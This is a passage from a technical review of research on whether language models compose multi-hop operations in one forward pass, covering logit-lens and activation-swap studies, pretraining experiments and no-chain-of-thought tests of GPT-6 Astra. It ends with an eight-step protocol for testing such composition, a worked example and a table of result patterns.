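Correct answers may also come from shortcuts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "United States" because her name and that country often occur together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in the training text. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a narrower precaution, excluding parks and landmarks in their country's capital,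 so some of their models' correct answers may still come from shortcuts.

### Two tasks, layer by layer

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 to see how it reached its correct answers. They scored the input, the intermediate result and the answer by the reciprocal of each one's first-token rank among all tokens, so a token ranked tenth scored 1/10. At each layer, they kept the best score for each from any token position in the question. Twelve of the 18 tasks had enough correct answers for this analysis.

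In the Spanish antonym task, the input word "bogus" is visible first, the English antonym "authentic" emerges in intermediate layers, and the Spanish word "auténtico" follows. This order matches finding the antonym and then translating it. A model could also translate first and then find the antonym in Spanish, so the researchers counted either intermediate result as a sign of composition.

The film task asks for the birth year of a film's director. For *Cape Fear*, the intermediate result is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942. The logit lens shows the year emerging in the later layers, with no sign of Scorsese before it. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this processing direct, and they call the pattern in the antonym task compositional. The label "direct" is provisional because the logit lens can miss an intermediate result that the model holds in another form. A second decoding method, in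 which the model itself turns a copied activation into a token, gave similar results.

In 82% of the examples, the intermediate result's highest score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most examples either clearly showed an intermediate result or clearly lacked one. Nearly all the antonym examples showed one, and almost none of the film examples did. The arithmetic tasks were less consistent, and their results could depend on whether the number to be added was 10 or 100.

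The mechanism was only weakly related to accuracy in Llama 3 and in most of the other four models, although r² reached 0.45 in one of those four. In many tasks, the intermediate result was clearly visible even when the final answer was wrong. This suggests that the model often completes the first step and fails at the second, as the small networks did with isolated facts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then tested whether the visible intermediate results affect the answer. They copied activations between tasks that share a first step but differ in the second. For example, one task is to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, and the other is to give the German translation of a different word's antonym. The researchers take the activation that holds the English antonym in the German task and insert it at layer 18 in the Spanish task. If the later layers use the inserted antonym, the output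 should shift towards its Spanish translation.

The output shifted only partly in this direction. On the researchers' scale, the original answer lost 0.95 and the predicted Spanish word gained 0.20. The German translation gained 0.24, so the activation must also have carried either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. Effects were smaller in tasks about companies. When the researchers moved the activation from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double", the output moved mainly towards the first task's final answer, so the activation may have held that answer instead of an intermediate sum. The antonym tasks are therefore fairly good evidence that the model applies operations in sequence, but the arithmetic tasks add little.

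### Which tasks a model answers directly

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model answers directly when a simple geometric relationship connects inputs to answers. For each task, they looked for one fixed vector v such that

u(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + v

Here e(x) is the average embedding of the input's tokens, and u is the output vector of the correct answer's first token. They fitted v on 100 examples and measured how closely the direction of e(x) + v matched that of u on the rest. Tasks with a closer match showed weaker signs of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across the twelve tasks). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

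They propose that models treat a well-represented mapping as a single operation, even if people would describe it as two, and compose only where no such mapping is available. "Film to director's birth year" could then be as basic to a model as "film to director". This would explain why tasks with the same formal structure lead to such different activations.

The correlation has other possible explanations. Birth years are similar, so their output vectors may also be similar, and a fixed shift towards years could score well without distinguishing one film from another. The geometry of the second step alone gave an r² of 0.51, and that of the first step only 0.02, as we would expect if the type of answer mattered most. With the second decoding method, the main correlation fell to 0.30. The result is a useful clue about when models compose, but nobody has changed the geometry of a task to test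 whether the mechanism changes too.

### Finding a country that the prompt never mentions

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a more precise intervention on Google's Gemma 2 models. A prompt might read "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the correct continuation is "Ottawa". Nothing in the prompt mentions countries or describes the task. Given 20 examples, the 27-billion-parameter model answered such prompts with high accuracy.

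If the model finds the country first, its representation of Canada should work for any question about Canada. The researchers tested this with inputs that could be cities, universities or landmarks, and with answers that could be capitals or telephone calling codes. One of their interventions works as follows:

1. They run a prompt that asks for capitals and ends with "Florence", so the correct answer is Rome.
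2. They run a second prompt that asks for calling codes and ends with "Oshawa", so the country is Canada.
3. They repeat the first run, but replace the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token with those from the second run.

If these heads carry the calling code, the model should move towards Canada's code. If they carry the country, it should move towards Ottawa, which is the correct answer to neither prompt. To measure this, the researchers used the difference Δ between the scores of the two capitals, before the model converts scores into probabilities:

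effect = (Δ before − Δ after) / Δ before

An effect of 0 means the swap did not change Rome's lead, and an effect of 1 means it reduced the lead to zero. If a lead of 8 becomes a deficit of 2, the effect is 10/8 = 1.25.

Two attention heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. In one test, the researchers copied these heads' outputs from prompts linking universities to calling codes into prompts linking cities to capitals. Before the swap, the capital of the university's country typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's answers. Afterward, it ranked in the top ten in at least 73% of cases and first in more than 40%. The heads' outputs were also similar for prompts about the same country, even when the type of input or answer differed. Heads in later layers then produced the capital or calling code.

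The model's accuracy, the effect of these heads and the separation between countries all grew with the number of examples in the prompt. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was much less accurate and had only a weak, noisy version of the same circuit.

This is stronger evidence for separate, reusable operations than finding a visible bridge would be. A code that worked only for one pair of operations could not have transferred from universities and calling codes to cities and capitals. But the experiment did not hold out any combination of facts, and countries must be among the most common bridges in ordinary text. The experiment shows that a large model composes in a well-practised area, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar bridge.

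The same study also examined numerical concepts in two-layer transformers trained from scratch. In one task, the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," requires the network to infer that it should add 4 and to answer 6. The researchers located the activations that represented the amount to add. The activations for different amounts lay almost entirely along one line, and moving along it changed the amount the network added roughly as expected. In a second task, where the network continued points around a circle, the activations for different radii lay on a smooth curve or surface within two dimensions. These results concern whether a network represents a parameter such as "4" separately from the number it acts on. The networks had to apply only one operation, so the results do not show whether they could apply several in sequence.

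Other studies of pretrained models have also found operations in successive layers. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, a 2025 study by Yang, Li and others, used interventions and the logit lens and found the compositional pattern consistently across its tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick found the pattern in only some of their own tasks, and they note that all these studies chose different tasks and designs. So a consistent result in one set of tasks does not show that models always work this way.

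*Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) located the two hops in different layers and at different token positions. Biran and colleagues corrected some failures by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones. This fits the experiments on looped networks, where the second lookup can use the layers that already store the fact it needs.

### A simple two-hop question after a trillion tokens

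*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested whether ordinary pretraining teaches models to compose facts that are all in the prompt. The 64 models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text, part of which other language models had rewritten. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory.

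Each prompt in the two-hop test has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, and three each link another person to one of those people, as in "Dan was born in the same year as Ann". The seventh prompts the model for the birth year of one of the linked people. Picking one of the three stated years at random gives 33.3% accuracy.

Nearly all the models stayed within five percentage points of this rate. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. If they followed the link on some questions and guessed on the rest, that score would mean they followed it on about a quarter of them:

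0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50

Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. The reported scores are already the best from two or three learning rates. The conclusion held for other wordings, answer formats and types of fact.

The difficulty is combining the steps. In a single-step test with five directly stated birth years, every model was at least 99.1% accurate without extra text, and the transformers were at least 99.5% accurate even with 500 extra tokens.

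The order of the sentences should make the two-hop question easier. The prompt gives Ann's birth year before it links Dan to her, so a transformer could look up the year while reading the link and store it at that position. The final question would then need only one more lookup. But predicting the words right after such a sentence in ordinary text seldom requires Dan's birth year, so the next-token loss may do little to train a model to look it up in advance. Teoh and colleagues' argument about belief states concerns the same weakness, that a model need not compute information needed only for later tokens. Allen-Zhu did not examine the models' activations, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

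### Why other models succeed

Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the success of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Models encounter cities, countries and capitals in many combinations during training, whereas the people in Allen-Zhu's prompts have random names and are linked only in the prompt. The Gemma 2 and Llama 3 prompts also included solved examples of the task.

The amount and kind of training also differ. Allen-Zhu notes that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 times as many tokens as the study's models of the same size. Size alone cannot explain the results, because Mu and Wang's looped Ouro models had at most 2.6 billion parameters and still solved most puzzles that put every fact in the prompt.

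Allen-Zhu's earlier work with synthetic data suggests that the training text is the main obstacle to learning multi-hop retrieval. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters could learn it if their training data included examples throughout. A transformer with added connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect on one such task. Small networks can therefore readily learn the skill, but a trillion tokens of web text barely teach it. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. This agrees with the experiments on stored facts, in which models generalised earlier when trained on more two-hop questions per single fact.

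A model can also use a fact it has already learned as a step in a new combination, as when Balesni and colleagues paired such a fact with an invented one. Such results are compatible with Allen-Zhu's if composition depends on how often a model has used a particular operation as a first or second step.

### Frontier models with written reasoning switched off

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the newest measurements ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought"). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model normally writes out its reasoning before answering. For this study, researchers told it to give the final answer immediately and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. They tested it on 37 existing benchmarks, 31 of which need only a single-token answer.

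Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly in a task that chains up to ten lookups. It also scored 100% on a causal reasoning benchmark and 77% on competition mathematics, but only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle. It can therefore do much more in one pass than follow a single link, but it cannot solve every problem with many dependent steps.

The researchers also estimated Astra's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when Astra succeeds at it half the time without written reasoning. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate depends heavily on how well they assume Astra would do on long tasks. Because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite had few long tasks, a direct fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks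 of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. The lookup score is more informative about composition than the time horizon, because a task that takes a person a long time may not require a long chain of operations.

Subramani tested Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new multi-hop questions, again without reasoning tokens. The questions in one group identify a capital city in different ways but end with the same steps: find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

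| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a step. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 50 attempts. The drop to 20%, measured over 20 attempts, is too large to attribute to chance. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the extra step itself probably caused most of the drop, although the question also becomes harder to parse.

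Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of them need fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three. The test was informal, and Subramani is unsure whether the hop counts in the charts are off by one. Astra might also reach some answers without doing every hop. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, though, because Subramani made up many of the questions for the test. The contrast with ten perfect lookups suggests that how many hops a model can manage depends on what each hop requires.

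A model that answers without written reasoning can still benefit from additional input tokens. In the time-horizon study, adding the numbers 1 to 500 after the question raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Those numbers contain no intermediate results, but they give the network more token positions at which to compute.

It is also uncertain whether Astra's "one pass" is a single run through an ordinary stack of layers. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping gives it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, but Raschka lists looped layers as a rumour about Astra's architecture. Astra's scores are strong evidence that a current model can combine many steps without writing them down, but not that an ordinary transformer can.

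### What these studies can say about the loss

Studies of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Astra cannot test whether next-token prediction teaches a model to compose operations, because these models have no counterparts that differ only in the loss. Even if an intervention proves that one of them composes operations, the cause could be its architecture, its training text or any stage of its training.

Reinforcement learning may also explain some of Astra's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses it to train its reasoning models to reason. Practice at writing out solutions may have strengthened the operations that Astra later uses without writing, or improved its ability to chain them internally. Allen-Zhu cites evidence that reinforcement learning with checked answers mostly sharpens reasoning that the pretrained model already has, but also evidence that longer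 training can extend it. Without tests of Astra from before reinforcement learning, we cannot tell how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed.

The training text poses a similar problem, because it may have stated the intermediate results. A film's director may have been named many times in the same paragraph as the film and a birth year, or the text may have contained the answer to the whole question.

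Allen-Zhu's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of next-token pretraining, because it tested the models before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and used a known collection of text. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, which suggests that such pretraining can begin to teach two-hop composition. But every model trained on the same kind of text with the same loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

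## How to test whether a model composes at inference

A model can answer a two-step question correctly by composition, but also by recalling a memorised answer, guessing or writing out the steps. The eight steps below rule out these alternatives in order. The first four concern the questions and answers, so a tester can apply most of them to any model. Steps 5 to 7 need access to the model's activations, and step 8 needs copies of the model saved during training.

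### 1. Confirm that each operation works alone

The tester first asks for f(x), then asks for g(f(x)) in a question that names f(x). The test includes only questions where the model gets both steps right. Without this check, a model that doesn't know who directed a film would seem unable to compose.

When a task's steps can be done in either order, as in translating a word's antonym, Khandelwal and Pavlick require the model to get each single step right for both orders.

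The check also makes models hard to compare, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a small model gets both steps right separately for 100 questions about famous people and combines them in 50. A large model gets both steps right for 1,000 questions, including those 100, and combines them in 300. The small model scores 50% and the large one 30%, even if the large model does better on the 100 questions they share. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on questions designed to exclude shortcuts, and compared models only on questions for which every model in the comparison got both steps right separately.

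### 2. Choose what to hold out

Testing a familiar pair of operations on new inputs rules out only a memorised list of answers. A network trained on "add 10, then double" could learn 2x + 20 as a single operation and apply it to any number. Defining the operations by arbitrary tables prevents this, but a model can still sometimes infer an answer by elimination. In the ten-digit example, "A then B" is itself a reordering of the ten digits, so if training includes nine of its ten entries, the last answer must be the one remaining digit.

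A held-out pairing rules out a separately stored operation for "A then B", but it doesn't rule out substitution. Only a held-out bridge tests whether the second operation accepts a value that the network knows from single-step examples alone, so success on an easier split doesn't establish that it does.

When a test uses stored facts, the tester should also vary the two hops separately. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on two-hop questions could use an isolated fact in the first hop but not in the second, and an average over both cases would hide the difference. The tester can seldom hold anything out of a pretrained model's training data, but can regain some control by teaching the model invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did.

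### 3. Prevent written steps

Chat models tend to write out their reasoning unless told otherwise. Yang and colleagues turned each question into a fill-in-the-blank prompt and instructed the models not to reason. They also excluded correct answers that included the intermediate result, such as "1984, United States", or listed several candidates.

Even a few missed cases can distort the score. GPT-4o combined the steps in 92.8% of these questions when it wrote out its reasoning and 7.6% when it did not. If it wrote out the steps for one question in ten and the tester overlooked this, its apparent one-pass score would be about

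0.1 × 92.8% + 0.9 × 7.6% = 16.1%

If a model can reason in hidden text, the tester has to confirm that it used no reasoning tokens, as researchers did when they tested GPT-6 Astra. When an answer has several tokens, each one takes another forward pass, so a claim about one-pass composition should rest on the first token that distinguishes the right answer from the alternatives.

### 4. Remove shortcuts

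A model may guess the answer from the wording of a question. If a question ends with "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of", "United States" is a good guess whoever the question is about. To find such cases, Yang and colleagues masked the subject, replacing "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person". In a second version, they removed the whole description of the year. They excluded a question if a model answered it correctly in full and also gave the right answer to either masked version.

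Masking can't detect a memorised association between the subject and the answer, because it removes the subject that triggers the association. To exclude questions that a model could answer from such an association, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections, as a substitute for the actual training text, which is seldom available. They kept a question only if no document mentioned both its subject and its answer under any of their known names. The models still did well on the question types they were best at when the researchers extended the check to the whole web with Google Search.

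The researchers also removed questions in which the subject's name suggests the bridge. For example, a model can guess that the University of Washington is in the United States from its name alone. Solved examples in a prompt can also leak information, so Khandelwal and Pavlick excluded examples that shared a value with the question.

When Yang and colleagues built a comparison set with the same mix of question types but none of their precautions, average scores were about three times as high. In Press and colleagues' older test set about celebrities, 85% of the questions had a subject and answer that appeared together in a single public collection of training text.

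The search also changes the mix of questions. Places and their countries often appear together, so only 166 of the 7,232 remaining questions have a country as the bridge, while 6,975 have a year. GPT-4o combined the steps in 84.5% of the country questions it could be scored on but only 5.7% of the year questions, so its overall score of 7.6% mostly reflects the year questions. Testers should therefore report results separately for each type of bridge. The search may also remove questions that a model answers by composing, since a subject and answer can appear together without the model relying on that association.

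### 5. Look for the intermediate result

The tester next looks for f(x) in the activations. The main danger with a probe is that it may learn the task itself instead of reading the result from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this by training the same kind of probe on a control task. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The model has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

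selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but much better at memorising the control labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

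The control also affected which layer looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second. So a tester who chooses a layer by accuracy alone may choose the one where a probe can most easily memorise. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the property of interest or on something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it does not show that the information is missing.

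*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task in which the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy may therefore depend on the representation as well as the probe, for example on how easily the probe can identify each word.

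A control is more useful when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state would succeed. States from earlier in the chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, so their predictions depended on more than position.

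For composition, the right control depends on the operation:

- **Stored facts.** The tester can evaluate the probe on books that were not in its training set. If the title gives no clue to the author, the probe must get the author's identity from the model.
- **Arithmetic.** If a linear probe can read x, it can also read x + 10 by adding a constant, and it can read x + 37 equally well. It therefore can't show that the model has computed x + 10.
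- **The final answer.** A probe may seem to read the author when it really reads the author's birth year. Shuffling the author labels among questions with the same answer gives a control for this.

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, used a related control for arithmetic. In expressions such as (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, they tested whether activations at the plus sign were more alike when the sums were closer. Across all operators, in both networks they studied, distances between activations at an operator correlated at about 0.31 with differences in that operator's own result. They correlated less with differences in the results of other operators in the same expression, at 0.12 in one network and 0.17 in the other. This suggests that the networks encoded each partial result at the corresponding operator, but Russin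 and colleagues did not intervene to test whether the networks used it.

The logit lens has no trained parameters, so it can't memorise labels, but it can fail to distinguish values whose names begin with the same token. For example, "modern" and its Spanish translation "moderno" can both start with the token "modern". Khandelwal and Pavlick excluded such cases from their analysis.

An intermediate result may exist even if neither method finds it. The model may use a private code, spread the result over several token positions, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The tester can still go on to the next step, swapping whole activations, because it doesn't require reading them.

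### 6. Replace the intermediate result

A model might not use an intermediate result even if that result is readable. Its later layers may lack the second operation for that value, need the value in a different form, or get the answer by another route.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally more than a description of someone else did. They then checked whether strengthening this recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

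A more direct test is to replace the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes to one that the tester predicted beforehand. Suppose the main question asks for the birth year of the author of *Orlando*, Virginia Woolf. A second question, the donor, asks for the nationality of the author of *Beloved*, Toni Morrison. The tester copies the activation thought to hold Morrison into the main question. Morrison was born in 1931, so the possible outcomes are:

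- **1931.** The later layers applied "birth year" to the inserted author.
- **American.** The activation carried the donor's answer or its instruction to give a nationality.
- **1882.** The model did not use this activation, or it had another copy of Woolf elsewhere.
- **Anything else.** The swap may simply have disrupted the calculation.

The donor question needs a different final operation because, if both questions asked for a birth year, an activation that held only the donor's final answer would also produce 1931. The swaps in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* avoided this problem in the same way.

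Zhang and colleagues used the opposite test. They replaced the activation for the bridge entity with one for the same entity taken from another fact, which should leave the answer unchanged. The answer could also stay the same because the network ignored that activation, so as a control they replaced it with random noise, and accuracy fell. They also replaced the activation at the final relation with one from a question with a different answer, in case the original already held the correct answer.

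#### When the intervention supplies the structure

Swapping a whole activation may change more than the intermediate result. To isolate the result, researchers often fit an invertible map φ that gives the activation h new coordinates. They replace only the coordinates assigned to the intermediate result, then map back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_donor))

Researchers fit the map φ so that the network gives the answers their hypothesis predicts after each swap of activations, then measure how often it does so on new examples. A linear φ can only select directions that already exist in the activations, but a more flexible φ can do much of the calculation itself.

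*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on φ, this method can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every input produces a different activation, so φ can recover the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate result from it. In the *Orlando* example, φ could contain its own table of authors and birth years. The proof also assumes that every possible output has an activation that produces it, so φ⁻¹ can select one that gives the predicted answer. Finally, it assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order.

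This happened in their experiments with Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Networks with random weights could not do the task, but with a flexible φ even they matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave near-perfect results from the start of training. Results with a linear φ followed the model's ability more closely, although they sometimes exceeded its accuracy.

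The flexible map failed when the test used names that were not in the data used to fit φ. This suggests that a tester who fits a map should start with a linear one, repeat the test on a copy of the network with random weights, and evaluate the map on bridges that were not used for fitting. These checks don't determine how flexible φ should be, because a linear map will miss a result that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear. Swapping whole activations avoids the problem because there is no map to fit, but it requires the controls for unwanted information described above.

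### 7. Check whether the same component does both jobs

A model can pass the swap test using a copy of an operation that works only in composites. To check for this, the tester finds the component that applies g in the composite and disables it. If this disrupts both composite questions and questions that need only g, but not unrelated ones, the model probably uses the same component for both. A stronger test is to isolate the component and give it inputs directly, as Exoo and colleagues did with their adder.

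An ordinary transformer that keeps a second copy of its operations in later layers will fail this check even though it composes.

The tester also has to avoid crediting one component with two separate operations. In their study of readouts for image changes, *Support×Operation Factorization*, Wang and colleagues call this error "operation laundering". If a scoring method matches each operation to whichever slot responds most strongly, two operations can share a slot and both receive credit. Wang and colleagues instead require each operation to have its own slot and fix the matching before testing the withheld combination. The same rule would apply to a claim that a language model has separate components for "author of" and "birth year".

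### 8. Repeat at training checkpoints

A model's ability to compose may appear and later decline during training, so a single test can capture a temporary phase. Testing saved copies from different stages of training also shows whether the proposed mechanism appears at the same time as the ability. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, for example, the same-entity swaps began to work as accuracy on new questions rose. The tester should also confirm the bridge's location at each stage, because in these networks it changed during early memorisation and then stayed the same.

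Yang and colleagues examined 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. Because they knew the order of the text, they could confirm that the model had never seen a question's subject and answer in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which the model knew both steps at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered only 13 of these correctly at any stage, and in 12 of the 13 it learned the single steps first. This order is consistent with composition, but one ability can appear before another without causing it.

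### A worked test

Suppose a tester prepares 1,000 questions of the form "In which city was the author of this book born?" The tester searches the training text and, for any question, finds no document that mentions both the book and the city. The model answers without writing any steps, and the tester scores only the first token that distinguishes the answer from other cities.

The model gets both single steps right for 900 questions and answers 540 of those composites correctly. The compositionality gap is therefore

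(900 − 540) / 900 = 40%

The tester then replaces each book's title with "a book". The model still answers 100 of the 540 questions correctly, perhaps because it always guesses London. Excluding those 100 questions leaves 800, of which the model answered 440 correctly. Its adjusted success rate is 440/800 = 55%, so the gap is 45%, larger than it looked when the guesses were included.

For the swap test, the tester chooses the layer and token position using a separate set of questions, because choosing them on the test questions would favour a location that worked best by chance. The tester then picks 200 of the 440 questions at random and gives each a donor question that asks for a different author's birth year. The predicted answer is the city where the donor's author was born, which always differs from the original answer.

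The model gives the predicted city in 150 of the 200 swaps, or 75%. As a control, the tester repeats the swaps with an activation from a question about a third author, and counts how often the model still names the city predicted for the first donor. This happens 10 times, or 5%. If we treat the two sets of swaps as independent samples, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

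0.75 − 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.70 ± 0.07

The tester can therefore conclude that the model often uses an internal representation of the author to find the city in one pass, rather than only reacting to a disrupted activation. The donor questions asked for a year, not a city, so the activations probably did not carry the predicted cities.

The 75% applies only to the 440 questions that the model answered correctly without guessing. That is about 330 questions, or 37% of the 900 for which the model knew both steps. A failed swap does not prove that the model memorised the answer, because it may have stored the author somewhere else. The 360 wrong answers need a separate test, such as inserting a representation of the correct author that works in other questions. If this corrects the answer, the problem was in the first step or in the form of its result.

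Success on this test does not predict success on held-out bridges, because the authors may have served as bridges many times in training. The tester has also not checked whether the same component finds an author's birthplace when the question names the author. The test cannot show that next-token prediction caused the model's ability to compose.

### Result patterns and the claims they support

The table assumes that the model knows both single steps and writes no intermediate result, unless stated otherwise.

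| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The model fails composites in one pass but succeeds with written steps | It can combine the steps in writing, but does not reliably do so in one pass |
| It gives the same correct answers with the subject masked | None about composition, because it may be guessing |
| It succeeds on new inputs but fails on held-out pairings | It has learned particular combinations, possibly as single operations |
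| It succeeds on held-out pairings but fails on held-out bridges | It generalises beyond memorised pairs, by composing with separate copies of its operations or by substitution |
| It succeeds on held-out bridges, with shortcuts excluded | Its second step can use values known only from single-step examples |
| A selective probe reads the intermediate result, but swaps do not change the answer | It represents the result, but there is no evidence that it uses it at that location |
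| No method reads the intermediate result, but whole-activation swaps give the predicted answers | It uses the result in sequence, probably in a private code |
| Answers are correct, but neither reading nor swapping finds an intermediate result | It may answer directly, or the tests may have missed the result |
| Swaps through a flexible map work equally well on a network with random weights | None, because the map may be doing the calculation |
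| Swaps give the predicted answers, and the same component serves single-step questions | It composes by reusing an operation |
| Otherwise identical models, trained with different losses, differ on these tests over repeated runs | The loss affects composition in that setting |
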